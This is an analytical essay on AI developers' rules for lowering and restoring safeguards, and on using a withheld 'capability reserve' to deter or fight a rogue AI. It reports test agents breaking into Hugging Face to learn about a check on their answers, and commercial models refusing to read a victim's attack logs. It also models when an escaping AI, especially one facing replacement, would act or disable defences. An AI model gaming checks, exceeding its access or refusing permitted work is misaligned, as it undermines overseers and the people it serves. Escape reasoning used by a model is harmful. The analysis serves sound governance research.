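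These rules still allow a fast response if people give permission beforehand. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the exchanges wrote those rules while everyone was calm. An incumbent could likewise instruct a defending AI to disconnect any machine on the incumbent's own network that shows certain signs of intrusion, without asking first. The AI would not be lifting its own restrictions, because people would already have decided what it might do. A false alarm would only disconnect a machine. A standing instruction to enter other people's networks would be much less safe, because a forged alarm could then cause the AI to break into them.

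## Rules for lowering safeguards and for restoring them

A company can write down in advance who may lift a restriction, on what grounds, and for how long. No leading developer appears to have published such a rule for fighting a rogue AI. The closest rule is the competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival has released a dangerous system without such safeguards.

### OpenAI's four conditions

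OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets out which dangerous abilities the company tracks and what safeguards each level of ability requires. Its competitor clause allows OpenAI, under four conditions, to require less of its own models in a tracked area, such as hacking, if another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" ability in that area without comparable safeguards.

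1. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. The framework sets no standard of proof.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The framework does not specify whether the announcement comes before the change or after it.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI makes this judgement itself and does not define "meaningfully".
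4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim.

The last condition matters most. Suppose two careful companies rate 10 on some scale of protection and a careless one rates 2. Both careful companies could drop to 3, but neither could then cite the other's drop to justify going lower, because a company has to stay above the rival it cites. The condition prevents a downward spiral among companies that follow it, but the least protective company still determines how far the others can drop.

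Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the company's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The four conditions do not apply at that step, so a rival's weak safeguards could change the outcome of an ordinary launch decision.

### Whether the clause survived the 2026 rewriting

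On 18 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework and involve outside organisations, but did not mention the competitor clause.

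The clause probably still stands, because OpenAI does not appear to have replaced its April 2025 framework by the end of November. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under that framework on 1 September, although the text had expected an update before any model reached that level. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework, still in progress, for the safety documents the company wants before each large training run. OpenAI then published an overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. A detailed summary of that overview, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes protections for each stage of a model's life but reports no new framework.

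*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. Rivals may soon have to meet the same standards, in which case OpenAI would rarely need to lower its safeguards to match theirs.

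OpenAI will interpret the new text, whatever it contains. Fortune (2026) reported that in February safety experts accused the company of skipping misalignment safeguards that the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for hacking. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also operate by itself for long periods. The April 2025 text supports either reading. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model has High ability in any tracked area, but this provision appears in a table row about long-range autonomy. A competitor clause has at least as many debatable terms, and no outsider has the power to settle what they mean.

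### How other companies' texts compare

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, compares these clauses. It found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to rivals' models in them, explicitly or implicitly. The table gives the clauses as of that month, along with Anthropic's earlier and later versions.

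| Company and text | How a rival's conduct matters | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Restrictions may loosen in an "extreme emergency", if AI can help stop a reckless actor who threatens imminent catastrophe | Consult government authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Safeguards may drop if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
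| Anthropic, version 3.0, from February 2026 | The company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead | Publish safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards may drop if a rival's dangerous system lacks comparable ones | Meet the four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security may drop if public models with weaker security are about as capable | No matching list of conditions |
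| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if it uniquely enables a catastrophe | Nothing extra, since the rating itself changes |
| Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | Risk is the help a model gives beyond existing tools, possibly including rivals' models | Nothing extra |

Anthropic has changed its position most. Its earlier policies committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, with the competitor clause as an exception. Semafor and Transformer reported in February 2026 that Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. The comparison with rivals is now part of the rule, so a company with a clear lead might have reason to pause, but one in second place has none.

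Google DeepMind moved slightly the other way. In February 2025 its framework made the company's adoption of safety measures depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September, but kept the argument that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

Meta's approach is the least visible from outside. OpenAI has to announce that it is lowering its safeguards. Under Meta's definition, however, a rival's release can prevent a model from counting as critical at all, so Meta would have no safeguards to lower and nothing to announce. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

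### Adding little risk and stopping a threat

Companies can give two different reasons for lowering a safeguard. The marginal-risk justification is that a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, so a company adds little harm by offering it too. The defensive justification is that someone needs that ability in order to stop a threat.

Under the marginal-risk justification, the company does not have to show that lowering the safeguard does any good. It can lower the safeguard for all its customers and keep it low as long as the rival's product stays on the market. The defensive justification requires a benefit, and it covers only the people and tasks that provide it, and only while the threat lasts.

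A rogue AI supports only the defensive justification for lowering safeguards. Criminals generally can't hire a rogue AI, so its existence doesn't give them an ability that a developer's refusals would otherwise deny them. A second AI could also still do harm if it escaped. A developer that cited a rogue AI as a reason to relax its safeguards for everyone would be using an emergency to justify a commercial decision.

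Anthropic's 2023 clause is the only one in the table that rests on the defensive justification. Williams and colleagues describe it as a precursor to the broader 2024 clause, but the 2024 clause replaced a rule about stopping a catastrophe with one about not making a catastrophe much worse. With that change, Anthropic removed the only published text that fits the reserve argument.

OpenAI's clause is poorly suited to a rogue AI. It refers to another developer's system, and an AI of unknown origin may have no identifiable developer. The framework also treats an AI's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown as a research area, and only tracked areas can trigger the clause. Because a rogue AI operates without safeguards, OpenAI could meet the fourth condition by keeping almost any safeguard.

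Sometimes both justifications apply. When commercial models refused to read Hugging Face's attack logs, an open-weight model of roughly similar ability would read them, so the refusals obstructed a victim and prevented little misuse. The marginal-risk justification was reasonable there because anybody could download the open-weight model. It would have been much weaker if the only comparable model had belonged to a rival that vetted its customers.

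A company can also argue for equipping defenders before there is any emergency. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says AI gives defenders a brief advantage, and the company wants them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers catch up. This argument may be right, but it has no end date, so it supports a change in the ordinary rules, which a company should make openly as a permanent policy.

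### GovAI's objections to the marginal-risk justification

Williams and colleagues accept that it seems reasonable to relax a safeguard that no longer makes the world appreciably safer, but they doubt that a company can tell when this is so. The company would have to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not raise the total risk.

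Companies struggle with the first of these even for their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still unsure whether the model needed them. A company that judges a rival from press releases and published test scores will know less, and the rival may keep some of its safeguards secret. Commercial pressure may also lead a company to overrate the rival's model and underrate its safeguards.

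How much relaxing a safeguard adds to total risk depends on the kind of harm. Relaxing a safeguard against misuse adds nothing only if criminals already know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing by combining the two models. Williams and colleagues consider this last condition unlikely to hold. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of users, so each company that relaxes its safeguards adds to it.

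The justification is weakest for loss of control. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could double the risk. If each model's chance is independent, the total is 1.99% for two models and 9.6% for ten. The tenth company adds almost as much risk as the first, so it cannot justify lowering its safeguards by pointing to its rivals' carelessness.

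Lowering safeguards can also go wrong gradually. If six companies each accept half a percentage point of extra risk as too small to matter, the total rises by three points without anyone making a large decision. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom set off by a single defector. They compare using the clauses that allow lower safeguards to an airline asking to lower its safety standards because a competitor has had more deaths, which a regulator would be unlikely to allow.

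The brief mentions a similar practice in one other field, virus research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated and AI companies are not. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit comparison with open models for security measures, although its position on safety measures is less clear. The objections to lowering safeguards are therefore strongest for misalignment safeguards and weakest for misuse safeguards when anyone can download a model with the same capability. The brief has not been formally peer reviewed, but most of its argument is simple logic that a reader can check.

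### Ackerman's escalator

Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's 2024 clause sets a date or condition for restoring the safeguards. Constitutional lawyers have thought for much longer about how to end exceptions to normal rules. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a scheme for states of emergency after terrorist attacks.

Under Ackerman's scheme, the executive may act alone for a week or two while the legislature meets. The emergency lapses unless a majority votes to continue it for two months. Each further two months requires a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, and 80% after that. He called this a "supermajoritarian escalator". South Africa's constitution has a version with fewer steps. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, a majority may extend it once by up to three months, and later extensions need 60%.

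Under this design, the powers lapse by default, so people who want to keep them must persuade others, and a growing minority can refuse. Renewal rules without this feature are weak. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976, for example, ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

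An AI company would have to shorten Ackerman's two-month periods, since a rogue AI that doubles every four days would double 15 times in two months. It would also need a panel to vote on each period. On a panel of five, Ackerman's thresholds would require three votes for the first two approvals and four for the next two. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing, a needed renewal fails 0.9% of the time when it takes three votes and 8.1% of the time when it takes four. If each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving, an unneeded renewal passes 0.12% of the time when it takes three votes and 0.003% of the time when it takes four.

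As time passes, the escalator therefore becomes more likely to end the response to a real emergency too soon. That suits terrorism, where Ackerman expected the danger of a second strike to fade. It suits a rogue AI less well, because a hidden copy may be most dangerous after people relax. A panel could partly allow for this by requiring only a simple majority to continue low-effort, reversible measures such as log analysis, and applying the higher thresholds to riskier releases.

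### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave a reason to doubt that any such rule fully works. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the American government grew through crises such as the two world wars and the Depression. After each one it gave up only some of its new powers, so it ended up larger than it would have been without the crisis. This happened partly because people came to see the new arrangements as normal. For example, the United States began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and still does.

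Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, but there are many exceptions. The same government ended rationing within about two years of the war. Some powers also last because they prove useful, so their persistence is not in itself evidence of abuse.

An AI company would have its own reasons to leave restrictions off after an emergency. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of model behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Switching the monitoring off would free about a sixth of the chips used for both, and those chips would soon be in use for something else. Customers would also build products on the less restricted model and complain when it began refusing requests again.

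Tighter restrictions can also outlast the emergency that prompted them. OpenAI added stricter isolation and monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* asks whether the next framework will make these emergency safeguards permanent. But a company left alone is more likely to keep looser rules than tighter ones, because it bears the daily burden of leftover safeguards, while other people bear most of the risk from missing ones.

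### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals have dealt with a smaller version of this problem for decades. Most limit which patient records each member of staff may open, but a doctor treating an unconscious stranger cannot wait for permission. Many record systems therefore have an exception, often called "break the glass", that lets staff open a record at once if they give a reason, which the system logs.

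Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital records system in 2006 and concluded that staff used the exception too often and too widely for it to be considered exceptional. In one month, staff used it to open the records of more than half the patients in the log, and roughly two in five users did so at least once. Many of the recorded reasons came from a preset list or were uninformative. The log had so many entries, with so little information in them, that nobody could realistically check it for misuse.

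Most of these staff were probably doing their jobs. Patients move between wards and colleagues cover for one another, so the ordinary permissions did not match the work. Røstad and Edsberg used the log to suggest better rules, so that staff would need the exception less often.

Later work may help with the auditing problem. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre tried to explain each time a record was opened at the University of Michigan's hospitals by using other data, such as an appointment between that doctor and that patient. Their method explained over 94% of these accesses, which would leave far fewer for a person to review. But they studied accesses in general, and true emergencies are more likely to be among the unexplained ones.

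One month of data from one region cannot show how often exceptions become routine elsewhere, but the mechanism would carry over easily to AI. If a cyber filter blocks defenders every day, they will ask for emergency access every day, and reviewers will start approving requests without reading them. A company can avoid this by treating a rise in emergency requests as a sign that its ordinary filter is wrong.

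### What nobody can undo

Expiry dates work on permissions. They have no effect on things that have already left the developer's control.

- **Leaked model weights.** In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Anyone with a copy can keep running it indefinitely.
- **Disclosed vulnerabilities.** Hackers published attack tools stolen from the US National Security Agency in April 2017. Microsoft had fixed the underlying flaw a month earlier, but in May the WannaCry malware used it to hit machines around the world that nobody had updated, including many in British hospitals.
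- **Self-spreading tools.** The Welchia worm of 2003 broke into Windows computers to delete another worm, Blaster, and install Microsoft's repair. Its traffic clogged networks, and although its maker had programmed it to delete itself later, nobody could call it back in the meantime. A self-spreading defensive AI would be harder still to recall.

Nobody can reverse a leak, so a company can limit the risk only beforehand. Suppose ten organisations each hold a copy of an unrestricted model and each has a 1% chance per month of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 9.6% after one month and 45% after six. A short release followed by verified deletion therefore carries much less risk than a long one. The developer can avoid handing out copies by keeping the model on its own servers.

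The developer can also make expiry automatic. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now manages its research workloads through a central "Control Room" that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If the Control Room fails, output from its most advanced models stops as well. An emergency permission could work the same way, so that the unrestricted model stops producing output unless someone has renewed its permission.

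Companies also have to decide the order in which to restore safeguards. When OpenAI resumed the work it had paused in July, it reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could safely restart. A company ending an emergency could apply the same principle by restoring every safeguard at once and then reviewing any lasting exception separately.

### A sample clause

The following illustrative clause omits who signs the first order and covers only releases that a developer can take back.

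1. Scope. The company may lift misuse safeguards for a verified organisation that is under attack, for named staff and named defensive tasks that restricted models cannot do. The model stays on the company's servers, and its monitoring and network limits stay on. A rival's weaker safeguards are not grounds for using this clause.
2. Expiry. Access ends automatically after 72 hours. A panel of five may renew it for a week by three votes, and after that for one week at a time by four.
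3. Logging. The company records the evidence, the decision, any dissent and everything the model does, in a store that neither the model nor the customer can alter.
4. Review. Within 30 days of the end of access, someone who took no part in the decision reads the record, confirms that the safeguards are back, and lists anything the company cannot reverse. The company publishes the number and length of releases. If it uses the clause more than five times in three months, it must revise its ordinary rules.

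### The clause applied to the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face would have qualified for lowered safeguards on Monday 13 July, when it cut off the intruders, because it was under attack and the filters had blocked the log analysis it wanted to do. The scope refers to an attack rather than a rogue AI so that a defender does not have to know whose agents are involved. OpenAI's competitor clause would not have helped that day, because the agents turned out to be OpenAI's own and nobody had confirmed anything about another developer.

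Access granted on 13 July would have ended on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The log analysis took hours, so the first period would have been long enough. One renewal would have extended access until 23 July, covering the day OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests.

The clause would not have helped if Hugging Face had never asked for access. It would be useful only if the message customers see when a filter blocks a request mentioned emergency access and gave them a way to apply.

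The greater difficulty is that the harm came from safeguards OpenAI had lowered for routine testing, not in response to an emergency. The April 2025 framework calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. The sample clause would not have covered those test runs because it applies only to customers under attack.

OpenAI could apply the same expiry rule to tests. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, so a 72-hour permission would have run out on 10 July. An agent found working Hugging Face credentials that day, and the break-in happened the next day. Someone would have had to decide on 10 July whether to continue, though they might well have said yes, as the on-call staff did after the alert of 27 June.

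## How a reserve affects rivals before it is used

An incumbent may hold a reserve for years without releasing it. During that time, AI systems, rival developers, foreign governments, thieves and the incumbent's own staff can learn that it exists and change their behavior in response, which could make an emergency more or less likely.

### How a reserve might deter a rogue AI

An AI that expects a strong response may decide that going rogue is not worth attempting. Gruetzemacher argues that credible plans to contain a rogue AI, along with resilient infrastructure and institutions, could deter an AI in this way because they would make it less certain that a takeover would work.

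A capability reserve can deter an AI from escaping if the AI expects defenders to use it. Suppose an AI values a successful escape at 100, deletion after a failed one at 0, and staying under its developer's control at 40. Escaping is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 40%. If that chance is 50% against restricted defenders and 20% once they release the reserve, an AI that is certain they will release it will not try to escape.

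A reserve can deter a rogue AI only if the AI knows about it, either from its training text or from what it reads later. But publishing the details would help the AI prepare. A developer could announce that the reserve exists and how quickly staff released it in drills, while keeping the methods secret.

The AI also has to believe that somebody will release the reserve in time. If it puts the chance of release at *c*, it will estimate its chance of success at 50 − 30*c* percent, and it will stay only if *c* is above one third. A public dispute over who may authorise the release would lower *c*. Gruetzemacher points out that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, so food stocks and backup power make the threat of a shutdown more believable.

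To deter an AI, the reserve must be hard to disable before it is released. An AI with an 80% chance of disabling it first, by stealing a key or corrupting the stored model, would have a 44% chance of success and would act. The released reserve must also be strong enough that the AI expects to lose. A reserve that cut the AI's chance of success only from 50% to 45% would not deter it.

### An AI with little to lose

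The main counterexample is an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon. If it values its remaining weeks at 2 instead of 40, it will act whenever its chance of success is above 2%. The same reserve, which leaves it a 20% chance, no longer deters it.

Many AI systems could be in this position. Anthropic, for example, released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. Nobody knows whether a model would see its successor as a replacement or as a continuation of itself, which would matter a great deal here.

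A developer could also make staying more attractive. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. If a promise like this raised the value of staying from 2 to 30, the reserve would deter the AI again. Without the reserve the AI would still act, because its 50% chance of success exceeds 30%. The promise and the reserve together would therefore deter an AI that neither would deter alone, provided the AI believes both and cares about being preserved.

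Deterrence can also change how an AI goes rogue without preventing it. An AI that expects defenders to grow stronger every month has a reason to act early, and one that fears the reserve has a reason to hide until it can disable the reserve. The July attack on Hugging Face was similar in that OpenAI's agents broke in mainly to learn about a check they expected on their answers. This is weak evidence about deterrence, because the agents were worried about a test score rather than defenders.

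### Rivals, thieves and careless owners

A rival can see that an incumbent is withholding a powerful model, but not why. Even if the incumbent calls the model an emergency reserve, the rival has to consider that it could be a weapon. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one side's steps to protect itself make the other side feel less safe. The rival may respond by building an unrestricted model of its own, and then two such models could leak or escape.

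The reserve also attracts thieves. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, a thief who copied the public product's weights would get the restricted product as well. Filters that the incumbent can easily remove in an emergency are also easy for a thief to remove. Trained refusals offer slightly more protection, since a thief would have to train them away.

The owner may also become careless because it has a fallback. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rogue AI appears that would cause a catastrophe unless stopped, and the reserve stops half of such AIs. The yearly risk falls to 1%. If the owner then relaxes its precautions and the chance of a rogue AI doubles to 4%, the risk is back at 2%. In general, a reserve that stops a share *e* of rogue AIs no longer lowers the risk once the owner's carelessness makes them 1/(1 − *e*) times as likely.

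The result is worse if the owner overestimates its reserve. An owner who thinks the reserve will stop 75% of rogue AIs might accept a rise in their frequency from 2% to 8% a year, believing the risk is unchanged. If the reserve actually stops only 25%, the risk is 6% a year, three times what it was without a reserve.

We can only guess whether developers would behave this way. A more hopeful possibility, based on the reserve argument, is that confidence in a fallback makes it easier for a company to keep its restrictions. Both could happen in one company, which might keep its customer safeguards strict while spending less on monitoring its own tests. A simple precaution is to set safety budgets and targets as if the reserve did not exist.

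### Nuclear latency and the race to rearm

Since 1946 nuclear strategists have debated a similar question about latency, the ability of a country without nuclear weapons to build them quickly. Ford's *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010) traces the idea that latency could deter to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an early American plan for international control of atomic energy. Its drafters knew that no international authority could stop a government from seizing the nuclear plants on its own soil. They proposed spreading the plants among the major powers, so that if one country seized its plants, the others could seize theirs.

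The writer Jonathan Schell developed this into a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons in *The Abolition* (1984). He reasoned that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so any country that secretly rearmed would soon face others that had done the same and would gain no lasting advantage. In Schell's phrase, which Ford quotes, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation."

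Michael Mazarr made a less drastic proposal in *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and in a book he edited two years later. Countries would keep their warheads, missiles and guidance systems but store them separately. They could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks, so they would keep some deterrence while removing the weapons from everyday politics.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found deterrence theory, argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that people should describe a country's nuclear status with a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and how soon. He had earlier compared describing nuclear status to asking whether Switzerland has an army, answering that it doesn't really, but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today.

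Schelling then considered a crisis in a disarmed world. Every responsible government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild their weapons, so each would hurry to rebuild its own. The first to finish could bomb its enemy's laboratories, or threaten to attack unless the enemy let inspectors in to find and dismantle them. It could describe either as self-defence. Governments would prepare for this in peacetime with rebuilding plans, target lists and drills. Schelling concluded that this would be "a nervous world", in which any war could become nuclear.

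According to Ford, Mazarr argued that countries would be very unlikely to plan to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford doubts this, arguing that the country that reassembled its weapons faster would have a strong reason to strike while it alone was armed, unless the slower country's facilities could survive an attack. In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replied to Schelling that Schelling's case rests on the seemingly limitless power of nuclear weapons, which would make them irresistible in a major crisis.

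These predictions are untested because there has never been a disarmed world. Latency does seem to influence allies. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the US secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to reassure Japan, which could build nuclear weapons but has not. Ford sees this as a country gaining security from weapons it does not have. But Japan was influencing an ally that wanted it to stay without nuclear weapons, which is easier than deterring an enemy.

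### What carries over to AI

Schelling's schedule applies here, so a reserve's deterrent value depends on how quickly it can be mobilised as well as on its size. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz worried that an aggressor might seize territory before its victim could rearm, then dare the victim to start a nuclear war to get it back. Weapons experts whom Ford interviewed feared attacks timed to end before the victim had rebuilt its arsenal. Similarly, a rogue AI that knew its opponent needed three days to unlock a model could plan to finish its attack within two days.

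A missile on a submarine at sea is hard to stop, but Schelling noted that if a country stores warheads apart from missiles, an enemy can destroy the missile, the warhead or the transport between them. An AI reserve also has several weak points, including the stored weights, the people who hold the keys, the computers that run the model and the connection to the defenders. A rogue AI could block the reserve by disabling any one of them. Spare copies and extra key-holders reduce this danger but give thieves more targets.

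Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, thought disarming too far was dangerous, because a few hidden weapons would be decisive in a world with no others but would matter little among hundreds. By the same logic, a rogue AI would gain most from surprise if defenders had been using only weak tools. This is a reason to give defenders strong tools in ordinary times, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do, and to keep a smaller reserve.

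Schelling's race to rearm is more likely among developers and governments than between an incumbent and a rogue AI. If an American company began unlocking its strongest models to fight a rogue, Chinese officials might see this as a bid for dominance and unlock their own. Schelling imagined that one way to avoid such a race was a hurried agreement for all sides to rearm together to a small, inspected level. Rival AI developers could also agree in advance on which models each would release against a rogue, and notify one another when they released them.

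Schell's argument does not apply well to a rogue AI, because it relies on the two sides having similar things to lose. Countries have cities and citizens, whereas a rogue AI may have nothing that an incumbent can threaten except copies of itself, which it may have hidden. The incumbent can therefore deter it mainly by convincing it that it would fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment.

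Rivals have reason to fear an AI held in reserve even if they trust its owner, because a released AI, unlike a bomb, might pursue goals its owner did not intend. Inspectors can search for nuclear factories, but they would find it much harder to confirm that nobody had copied an AI's files.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A reserve could provoke sabotage before anyone used it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that governments will disable any rival project that seems about to win dominance through AI or to lose control of it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

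Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying and rises to covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights or spoiling its training. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres, physical strikes on them and, finally, wider hostilities. Each government would hold back because it expected this response. Hendrycks and colleagues think this stand-off already exists by default and could prevent many losses of control, because a government that took reckless risks would expect its rivals to stop it.

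The threat of sabotage would deter people who run dangerous projects, but it would do little to deter an AI that had already escaped, because sabotaging its developer's data centre would not reach its copies elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the stand-off works only among rational actors who all understand the threat.

Their proposal also conflicts with the need for a reserve that is hard to disable. They advise governments not to fortify large data centres, since a country that could protect its AI might feel free to race ahead. They compare this restraint to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. An incumbent that followed this advice would leave its reserve open to destruction by a hostile government, and perhaps by a capable rogue AI. A rogue AI could also provoke a government attack by planting evidence that the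 incumbent was close to dominance.

They recommend openness to prevent misunderstanding, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. They suggest that AI inspectors could check a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing its code. Such inspections would also help an incumbent show what its reserve was for, though an inspector might struggle to judge a model if its developer had not measured all its abilities.

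Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (RAND, 2025). Mazarr, who had proposed virtual nuclear arsenals three decades earlier, restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat to attack isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also argues that there is no clear point at which to attack. A government that reached superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) before its rival struck could block the strike, which gives it a reason to hurry.

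*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also discusses the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress, and Wildeford doubts that sabotage would work in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A reserve would make progress even harder to see, because its owner deliberately keeps the strongest capability out of public use. A government that could see only released products would have to guess how much more its rival had, and fear would push the guess upwards.

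Mazarr adds that the proposal reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side knowing that its enemy could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither had a good reason to strike first. A standing threat to attack a rival's AI early would instead encourage each side to watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

### The Rideout strategy

In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still respond. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI systems, AI industry and society harder to cripple, and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. They aim to deter conflict and keep leaders' options open whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it.

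Mazarr proposes a similar alternative, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes while each dispersed and protected its computers, improved its intelligence gathering and prepared society for disruption. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues that resilience should be central to a competitive national AI strategy.

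| | Deterrence by sabotage | Rideout and similar strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Governments racing for dominance | Governments tempted to attack |
| Advice on AI data centres | Do not fortify them | Make the AI industry harder to disable |
| Likely effect on an unused reserve | Rivals may attack it | It is more likely to survive |
| Effect on an AI already loose | Little | Limits the damage it can do |

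Both strategies mainly concern rival countries, so applying them to a rogue AI takes some inference. Resilience has a clear advantage against a rogue AI because it still helps when deterrence fails. An AI that expects to be replaced next month may ignore every threat, but it will do less harm if power companies have repaired their software and hospitals can work offline. Rivals also have little reason to fear these preparations, since protecting a hospital does not help a country attack anyone.

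Other parts of the Rideout strategy could alarm rivals much as a reserve would. Tools for countering an adversary's AI weapons may work equally well for attacking its AI industry, and a government that protects its data centres may look as if it is preparing to race. Dispersing and heavily protecting data centres also makes them harder to shut down, both for an enemy and for their own government if the AI inside escapes control. The owner would need a reliable off switch that neither an enemy nor the AI could use or disable.
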